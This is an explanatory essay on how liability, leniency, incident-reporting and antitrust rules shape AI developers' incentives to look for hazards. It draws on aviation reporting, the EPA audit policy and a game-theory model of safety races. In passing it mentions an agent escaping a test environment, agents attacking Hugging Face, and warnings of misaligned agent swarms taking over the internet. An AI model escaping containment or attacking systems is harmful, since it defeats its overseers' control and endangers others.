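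It is hard to tell how many accidents these programmes have prevented. A joint government and industry safety team estimated that the risk of dying on an American airline flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, when voluntary reporting was spreading. But airlines were also improving their training and fitting better warning systems. In 2004 government auditors found that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for evaluating the NASA system, and NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The number of reports doesn't help much either, since it can rise when flying becomes more dangerous or when people become more willing to report. ACSF (2026), a safety group for charter airlines, concludes that its own reports can show where risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed.

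### Reports that nobody acted on

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing all 67 people on board. Investigators found 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, FlightGlobal reported. The data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have consulted at any time. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, counts 348 encounters within 500 feet on two of the area's helicopter routes between January 2018 and February 2025.

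Part of the danger came from the design of one of those routes. A helicopter flying at its maximum recommended height could pass about 75 feet below an airliner landing on one of the runways. FAA rules required the agency to review such routes every year, but it couldn't show that it had done so. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) says that the FAA had also not acted on warnings from local controllers. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* quotes testimony that the FAA mostly reviewed encounters one at a time, to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and that managers often discouraged reports because they made a facility look bad.

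Confidentiality had helped get the hazard on record. But somebody also had to look for a pattern in the records, and the agency with the power to move the helicopters had to want to know about the hazard.

### The EPA's audit policy

The EPA has offered leniency to companies under its Audit Policy since 1995. To qualify, a company must disclose a violation within 21 days of finding it, and before the EPA or anyone else was likely to discover it. The company must also take steps to prevent a repeat and usually has to correct the violation within 60 days. The policy doesn't cover repeated violations, those that caused serious harm, or those the company found through legally required monitoring.

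An EPA penalty has two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one that recovers what the company saved by breaking the rule. The EPA waives all of the first part if the company found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme, and 75% of it if the company found the violation some other way but met the other conditions. It can still collect the second part.

Suppose the $10 million fine consists of $8 million for seriousness and $2 million in savings. A company that found the violation through an audit would pay $2 million if it reported, less than the $3 million it expects to pay if it conceals the violation, so it reports. A company that found the violation by chance would pay $4 million, so it doesn't report. The policy rewards companies for looking for violations, which the FAA's waiver for pilots doesn't do. But the reward may be too small, since in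 the earlier example a company would pay for an audit only if the penalty afterwards was below $1 million.

### Whether companies that confess become cleaner

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested whether companies that use the policy later pollute less. They compared 688 facilities that had disclosed a violation with about 19,300 that hadn't but were in the same industries and had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. For the facilities that had to report toxic releases, they counted the releases caused by abnormal events such as ruptured tanks.

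After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer of these releases than the comparison group. They had averaged 1.7 a year, so this was about one fewer every three years. Inspectors also visited them 17% less often.

| Facilities that disclosed | Change in abnormal releases | Change in inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| No recent violations | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| Recent violations | No clear change | No clear change |

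The improvement came from facilities with a clean record, and inspectors seem to have recognised this, since they eased their scrutiny only of those facilities. In the published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) also report that companies that disclosed violations became more likely to comply with the law.

However, companies chose whether to disclose. A company that had just hired a better safety manager might have disclosed, but its spills might have fallen even without the policy. The results also give little support for using leniency to reform the worst companies. If AI developers responded in the same way, leniency would mainly help those that were already careful.

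Fear of inspectors seems to be one reason companies disclose violations. Toffel and Short cite earlier research in which facilities were more likely to disclose after recent inspections or enforcement, as Kaplow and Shavell's rule would predict. *Corporate self policing and the environment* found no such effect when it compared 551 companies that had disclosed violations with 551 that regulators had caught. But regulators often catch companies by inspecting them, so the comparison may have hidden the effect.

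### Whether companies report anything important

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor. More than 90% involved reporting and record-keeping, according to the summary in *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*.

These violations aren't always trivial, because a company that fails to report its toxic emissions leaves its neighbours uninformed. The policy's conditions also exclude many of the worst cases. But the cost of the repair probably matters too. A company that confesses must fix the problem for certain, while one that keeps quiet has to fix it only if it gets caught. Suppose the EPA waives the whole $10 million fine, the chance of detection is 30%, and the repair costs *F* million dollars. The company reports only if

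*F < 0.3 × (10 + F)*

which means that the repair must cost less than about $4.3 million. Correcting a form costs far less than that, and replacing a factory's pollution controls may cost far more. The $20 million fix in the worked example for AI would also be too expensive, so a developer in this position would keep quiet about the hazard even if the regulator forgave it completely.

### What happens to a report about AI

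California, New York and the EU now require developers to report certain serious incidents. California exempts the reports from public-records requests, and from 2027 a state office will publish yearly summaries without the developers' names. But California's law doesn't stop the attorney general from using a report against the developer that sent it, or a victim's lawyers from demanding the developer's own copy and the underlying records. In the EU, officials must protect confidential information but can use a report in their own investigations, and courts can order a manufacturer to give evidence to an injured person.

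Developers already have reason to worry that what they report will be used against them, since California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites problems that the company itself disclosed. The expected penalty for not reporting is also small. An incident during internal testing may leave no trace outside the company. If the state has a 1% chance of discovering it, California's maximum fine of $1 million for an unreported incident becomes an expected fine of at most $10,000.

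Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) are less worried about lawsuits. In *Catastrophic Liability*, they argue that thorough records protect responsible developers, and cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good documentation can reduce a nuclear operator's liability. But this does little to reassure a developer whose report would reveal a failure that nobody else knew about, and regulators need that kind of report most.

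### Protecting the report but not the developer

Suppose an AI incident does $10 million of harm, and victims have a 30% chance of proving that the developer was responsible. The developer expects to pay them $3 million. If reporting the incident would raise their chance to 90%, the developer would expect to pay another $6 million, so waiving a $1 million fine wouldn't persuade it to report.

A legislature could stop victims from using the report in court but let them use all other evidence. Their chance of winning would remain 30%, so they would be no worse off than if the developer had kept quiet. Regulators and other developers would also learn about the danger. A 2005 US law created a similar arrangement for hospitals, which can send analyses of medical errors to approved safety organisations. Injured patients generally can't use those analyses in court, but they can still use their medical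 records.

The alternative is to let victims use the report and to punish concealment more heavily. This is better for victims, but it may require very large fines. If the regulator catches 30% of concealed incidents, the fine would have to exceed $20 million to outweigh the extra $6 million in damages from reporting. If it catches only 1%, the fine would have to exceed $600 million.

Firms can also abuse protection for reports. Cyber insurers' lawyers already try to keep investigations of attacks out of court, and a developer might try to put every embarrassing test result into a protected report. The protection should cover only the report, not logs, test results or messages that existed before it. A developer should also lose the protection if it lies or leaves the problem unfixed.

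Near misses are an easier case because they have no victims to compensate. Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents, along with a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on the NASA system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that writes technical standards, would run the database. Like NASA, the institute doesn't punish the companies that would report to it. Developers could then warn one another about failures at little risk to themselves, but the database wouldn't give them a reason to pay for tests they would rather not run.

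### What aviation has that AI lacks

The NASA system now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, because near misses in aviation are common and easy to notice. A pilot who descends too low generally finds out within minutes. Some AI failures are similarly easy to notice, such as an agent escaping from a test environment. But slow harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, may never involve a specific incident that an employee could report.

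Pilots also have a personal reason to report, since it can save their licence. An AI engineer has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear being fired. A regulator's promise not to impose a fine does nothing to stop an employer from firing them. Anonymity is also harder to provide. Thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake, but only a few companies train frontier models, and the technical details of an incident could easily show which one was involved.

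Aviation also has an investigator, the NTSB, that is independent of the airlines and the FAA. Six weeks after the Washington collision, the NTSB called for an urgent ban on helicopters using part of the route while airliners were using the runway it crossed. The FAA removed that part of the route from its charts three days later. The full investigation took a year and produced 50 recommendations, 33 of them for the FAA. The NTSB can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, but it publicly rates the responses.

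AI has no comparable body with legal powers to investigate accidents. An investigator for AI could look for failures by regulators as well as developers, including dangers that both had overlooked. It would need the power to make developers preserve and hand over their logs, because the evidence of an AI accident is often on the developer's servers.

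## Whether incentives work when developers are racing

A developer could accept that a test is worth running and still skip it. It may have too little money to lose for the threat of damages to deter it, in which case compulsory insurance or shared liability can put more money at stake. It may also fear that a rival will skip the test and release its model first. The remedy for that is a rule that delays every developer equally.

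In the worked example, testing a model and fixing any hazard cost a strictly liable developer $4 million on average and saved it $10 million in expected damages. Suppose the test also delays the release, and the developer loses $8 million in sales to rivals. Testing now costs it $12 million, so it skips the test even if it could pay for any accident. The test is still worth running for society, because most of the lost sales go to another company. If every developer had to wait equally long, none would lose customers to a rival, and the cost of testing would fall back towards $4 million. Penalties can also work in a race, but they have to outweigh the lost sales as well as the cost of the test. In this example, damages more than 20% above the victims' loss would be enough.

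### Whether developers could pay for a catastrophe

Friedman argues that no AI company could pay for the worst disasters. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. An AI system might help someone spread a worse virus.

Trout asked whether AI developers could pay for a smaller loss of $20 billion, about the most that private insurers could cover for one company. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all have paid that much. Many start-ups plausibly couldn't, although Anthropic and OpenAI might have been able to raise the money from investors. Trout had previously treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem, and was surprised to conclude that other problems mattered more.

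The leading start-ups have since become much richer. In Trout's 2025 figures, Anthropic was worth about $60 billion and Elon Musk's xAI was worth $80 billion. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI business, was worth $1.77 trillion when it listed in June. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

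A $20 billion judgment would take about 15% of that money, and one equal to the damage from Hurricane Katrina would take about 95%. A disaster on the scale of the pandemic would cost more than ten times what the company was worth.

Losses between those extremes are harder to judge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he estimates the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer might have to sell new shares to pay that, and investors might not want shares in a company that had just caused such a disaster. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $807 billion on computing over the coming decade, though some agreements are conditional, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals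 about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). Much of its cash may be gone by the time a victim wins a lawsuit.

Friedman and Trout are mostly describing disasters of different sizes. The richest developers could pay for harms of several billion dollars, though smaller ones such as Mistral might not be able to. No developer could pay for harms of several trillion dollars.

A developer's inability to pay for all the harm it causes explains only some kinds of neglect. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $16 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $1.6 billion. A developer worth $1.5 trillion that expected to lose everything in the disaster would still gain $150 million in expectation by removing the danger. It would have too little reason to take a $1 billion precaution, but plenty of reason to run a $2 million test. If rich developers skip cheap tests, the cause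 must be something else, such as competition or a belief that they won't be held responsible.

### Whether competition is a better explanation

Trout doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, would behave much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of a major accident. If Trout is right, inability to pay isn't what drives their decisions.

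Anthropic now comes close to that experiment. It holds more than $80 billion, although it hasn't set the money aside for accidents. Amodei still warned in September that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom on safety. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, the company told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. It would admit outside evaluators unilaterally, but any broader slowdown would have to include the whole industry.

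Competing developers still have reason to work on some kinds of safety. Trout points out that a company that stopped its chatbot from inventing facts would win customers, so developers work hard on that problem. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such reward. In one survey, about 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Respondents were less likely to say it should have "much more" priority when the question's examples included biased AI, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are more neglected.

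Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in those practices. His account is plausible, but he is an executive describing his own company's success. The approach also works only for practices that job applicants can see.

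Developers can sometimes slow down on their own. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that OpenAI paused some training and work on its next model after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Hot Air quotes a post in which Amodei says that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But both companies were responding to dangers that had become obvious, and a developer has no such reason to stop for a danger it has overlooked.

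### A model of the race

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses game theory to work out when competition leads developers to abandon safety. In the model, two developers race to be the first to build a dominant AI system. In each round, a safe developer takes precautions and completes one step of the work, while an unsafe developer skips the precautions and works *s* times as fast.

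The first developer to finish wins a prize, and developers who tie share it. If an unsafe developer wins, a disaster wipes out everything it has gained with probability *p*. In the paper's calculations, the prize is 10,000 and a safe race takes 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 per round. The developers also share sales of 4 per round, and precautions cost 1 per round, but these amounts are too small to matter much.

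Suppose an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and has a 50% chance of disaster. The table shows what a developer expects to earn per round, ignoring the small amounts.

| Developer's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 75 | 37.5 |

Two safe developers share the prize and get 50 each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one always finishes first and wins the full 100. It wins 1.5 times as fast but keeps the prize only half the time, so its expected payoff is 75. Two unsafe developers share the prize, and each has an expected payoff of 37.5. Each developer does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both were safe.

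Han and colleagues assume that developers copy whoever is doing best. Unsafe conduct tends to spread if it earns more than safe conduct when half the developers are safe and half are unsafe. Here a safe developer would average 25, and an unsafe one about 56. For a large prize, unsafe conduct spreads even though the developers would do better if they were all safe when

*1 − 1/s < p < 1 − 1/(3s)*

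With *s* at 1.5, this means a disaster risk between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, skipping precautions is so dangerous that safe developers win without help. Below 33%, developers as a group earn more by being unsafe, because the extra speed is worth the risk.

It doesn't help to promise to be safe only as long as the rival is. A developer that starts out safe and copies its rival from the second round onwards has already fallen behind, so it loses the prize. This is a bad sign for developers' promises to pause if their competitors do.

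### Penalties and rewards in the model

In the model, other developers impose the penalties, not a government. A safe developer can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, but this also slows the safe developer. Safe developers can also reward each other with help, such as sharing knowledge or staff, which speeds up the recipient but slows the helper.

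Penalties can work even when they slow the punisher as much as the rival. If both slow to a standstill, the unsafe developer never reaches the prize, and punishers outcompete unsafe developers across the whole range from 33% to 78%. Weaker penalties work in only part of that range. Even where penalties work, unsafe developers can spread again if punishers die out, which can happen because developers that don't punish do just as well once everyone is safe.

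Rewards work only if the recipient gains more speed than the helper loses. If the helper gives up 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3, developers that help one another can hold out against unsafe ones when the risk is above 44%, compared with 78% without rewards. At a risk of 75%, unsafe conduct was rarer with these rewards than with penalties that slowed the punisher by 1.5 and the target by 3. But penalties usually worked at least as well, partly because safe developers can accept help without giving any.

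When the risk is below 33%, strong penalties can suppress fast development that would benefit the developers as a group. Rewards don't have this drawback. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when it is clearly dangerous. Since nobody can know the size of an overlooked risk, their advice seems to favour rewards.

However, the model includes only what developers gain and lose. If a disaster in the example also harmed outsiders by ten times the value of the prize, safety would be better for society at any risk above about 3%, instead of 33%. The developers' own incentives wouldn't change, so they would still race. Penalties would be much less likely to suppress useful work, and the argument for preferring rewards would be weaker.

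A government could also fine unsafe developers. In the example, two unsafe developers each expect to earn 2,500 from the race, while a safe developer facing an unsafe one earns nothing. A fine that was sure to be imposed would therefore have to exceed 2,500, a quarter of the prize, to make safety the better choice whatever the rival did. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with a prize worth billions. Han and colleagues found that their results held when an unsafe developer risked losing a round's earnings if caught, because speed mattered much more.

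A rule that blocks release until a developer has finished its tests would remove the advantage of speed. If the two developers then finished together, the safe one would expect 50 and the unsafe one 25, even without a fine. The rule would still depend on someone knowing which tests to require.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the winner takes the entire prize, everyone can see who is being unsafe, and developers copy one another instead of planning ahead. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, competition can encourage spending on safety. AI markets are probably between these cases, since several developers already earn large revenues though none has won.

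### Rivals that the rule doesn't reach

A rule can end a race only if it applies to the main competitors. If American developers had to wait for tests and Chinese developers didn't, the Chinese developers would still gain an advantage by moving faster. Amodei wants a slowdown that doesn't let China take the lead, so he also supports limiting China's access to advanced chips.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a newer model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that bears on this plan. Two rivals each decide whether to pause. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control of AI and whether the prize exists at all. There are four possible outcomes:

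- both pause
- both race
- both would like to pause but fear that the other won't
- the leader pauses and the other races to catch up

The article places Amodei's plan in the last group. In the model, the trailing country stops racing when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm than it had thought, and having fewer chips does not make it stop. Evidence of a neglected danger could therefore help end a race if both sides saw and believed it. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could be one way to share such evidence.

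An agreement would also need checking. The article points out that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new AI looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Governments have also shown little enthusiasm. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold the country back. Trump has since accepted some guardrails, provided they don't leave the United States far behind.

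Customers could also switch to openly released models if rules delayed closed ones or made them more expensive. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that heavy regulation would protect both companies from new rivals. Limiting the rules to large developers, as California does, reduces the burden on newcomers, but it also exempts small developers whose models may be dangerous. Once a model's weights are public, penalizing its developer doesn't remove the copies others have downloaded.

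### The lawsuit over slowing down together

Developers could try to end the race by agreeing to slow down, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei published his first essay on 12 September 2026, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported it the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent subscribers nationwide, and argue that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

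The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees at several leading developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement is some of the most direct evidence that competition discourages caution, and the plaintiffs are using it to argue that the companies were coordinating.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, and they accept that companies may ask the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The case may depend partly on whether publicly supporting a rival's proposal counts as an agreement.

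### The debate over an antitrust waiver

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", CBS News reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

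The case for a waiver is that developers may avoid even useful cooperation if they fear a lawsuit. The US government withdrew its guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and hadn't replaced them by July 2026, as the newsletter AI Central notes in *The “Safety” Cartel*. Holland & Knight finds that existing legal protections, including a law on joint research, would only partly cover a slowdown.

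Most antitrust specialists doubt that AI developers should get an antitrust exemption for safety work. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, argued that genuine safety work doesn't need an exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition.

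Antitrust guidance would probably be enough to allow much of the cooperation that helps developers find overlooked risks. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. AI developers could warn one another about a newly discovered flaw or share the cost of a test. Agreeing on when to release models or how fast to improve them is much riskier legally, because it limits what customers can buy. Guidance can't stop private lawsuits like the one in September, although courts may take it into account.

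A law that made every developer run the same tests would avoid most of this problem, because developers wouldn't need to agree among themselves. They could still try to shape the law to keep out new competitors, so legislators would need advice from people who don't work for the developers.

### What would separate the two explanations

If developers neglect risks mainly because they can't afford to address them, they should become more careful as they become richer, even if their rivals don't change. Researchers could test this at Anthropic by checking whether the share of its staff and computing power devoted to catastrophic risks rose as it became richer. According to Business Today, Anthropic had $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, and more than six times as much by June 2026. But its models, sales and legal duties also changed over that period, so a rise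 wouldn't prove much by itself.

Comparing companies gives some evidence against the solvency explanation. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades, Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher than Google DeepMind and Meta, although Alphabet and Meta have been rich for much longer. But Mistral, one of the smallest companies graded, scored lowest. The grades also cover much more than the search for new dangers.

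If competition is the main reason developers do too little safety work, a rule that delays every developer equally should lead to more of it than the same rule applied to only one. Researchers could measure each developer's safety spending, the time it spends testing before release and the number of dangers it investigates beyond those the law names. They could compare large developers before and after a new rule with smaller ones that it doesn't cover. The comparison would be rough, because there are few frontier developers and the smaller ones differ in other ways.

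The number of dangers that developers investigate beyond those listed in law would be especially useful for judging whether competition holds them back. Suppose a law gave every developer an extra month before release. If they used some of that month to look for unlisted dangers, competition had probably been stopping them. If they ran only the required tests, that would suggest lack of time wasn't the main reason they had neglected other dangers. They might think those dangers are unlikely or expect someone else to bear the harm, and slowing the race wouldn't change either belief.
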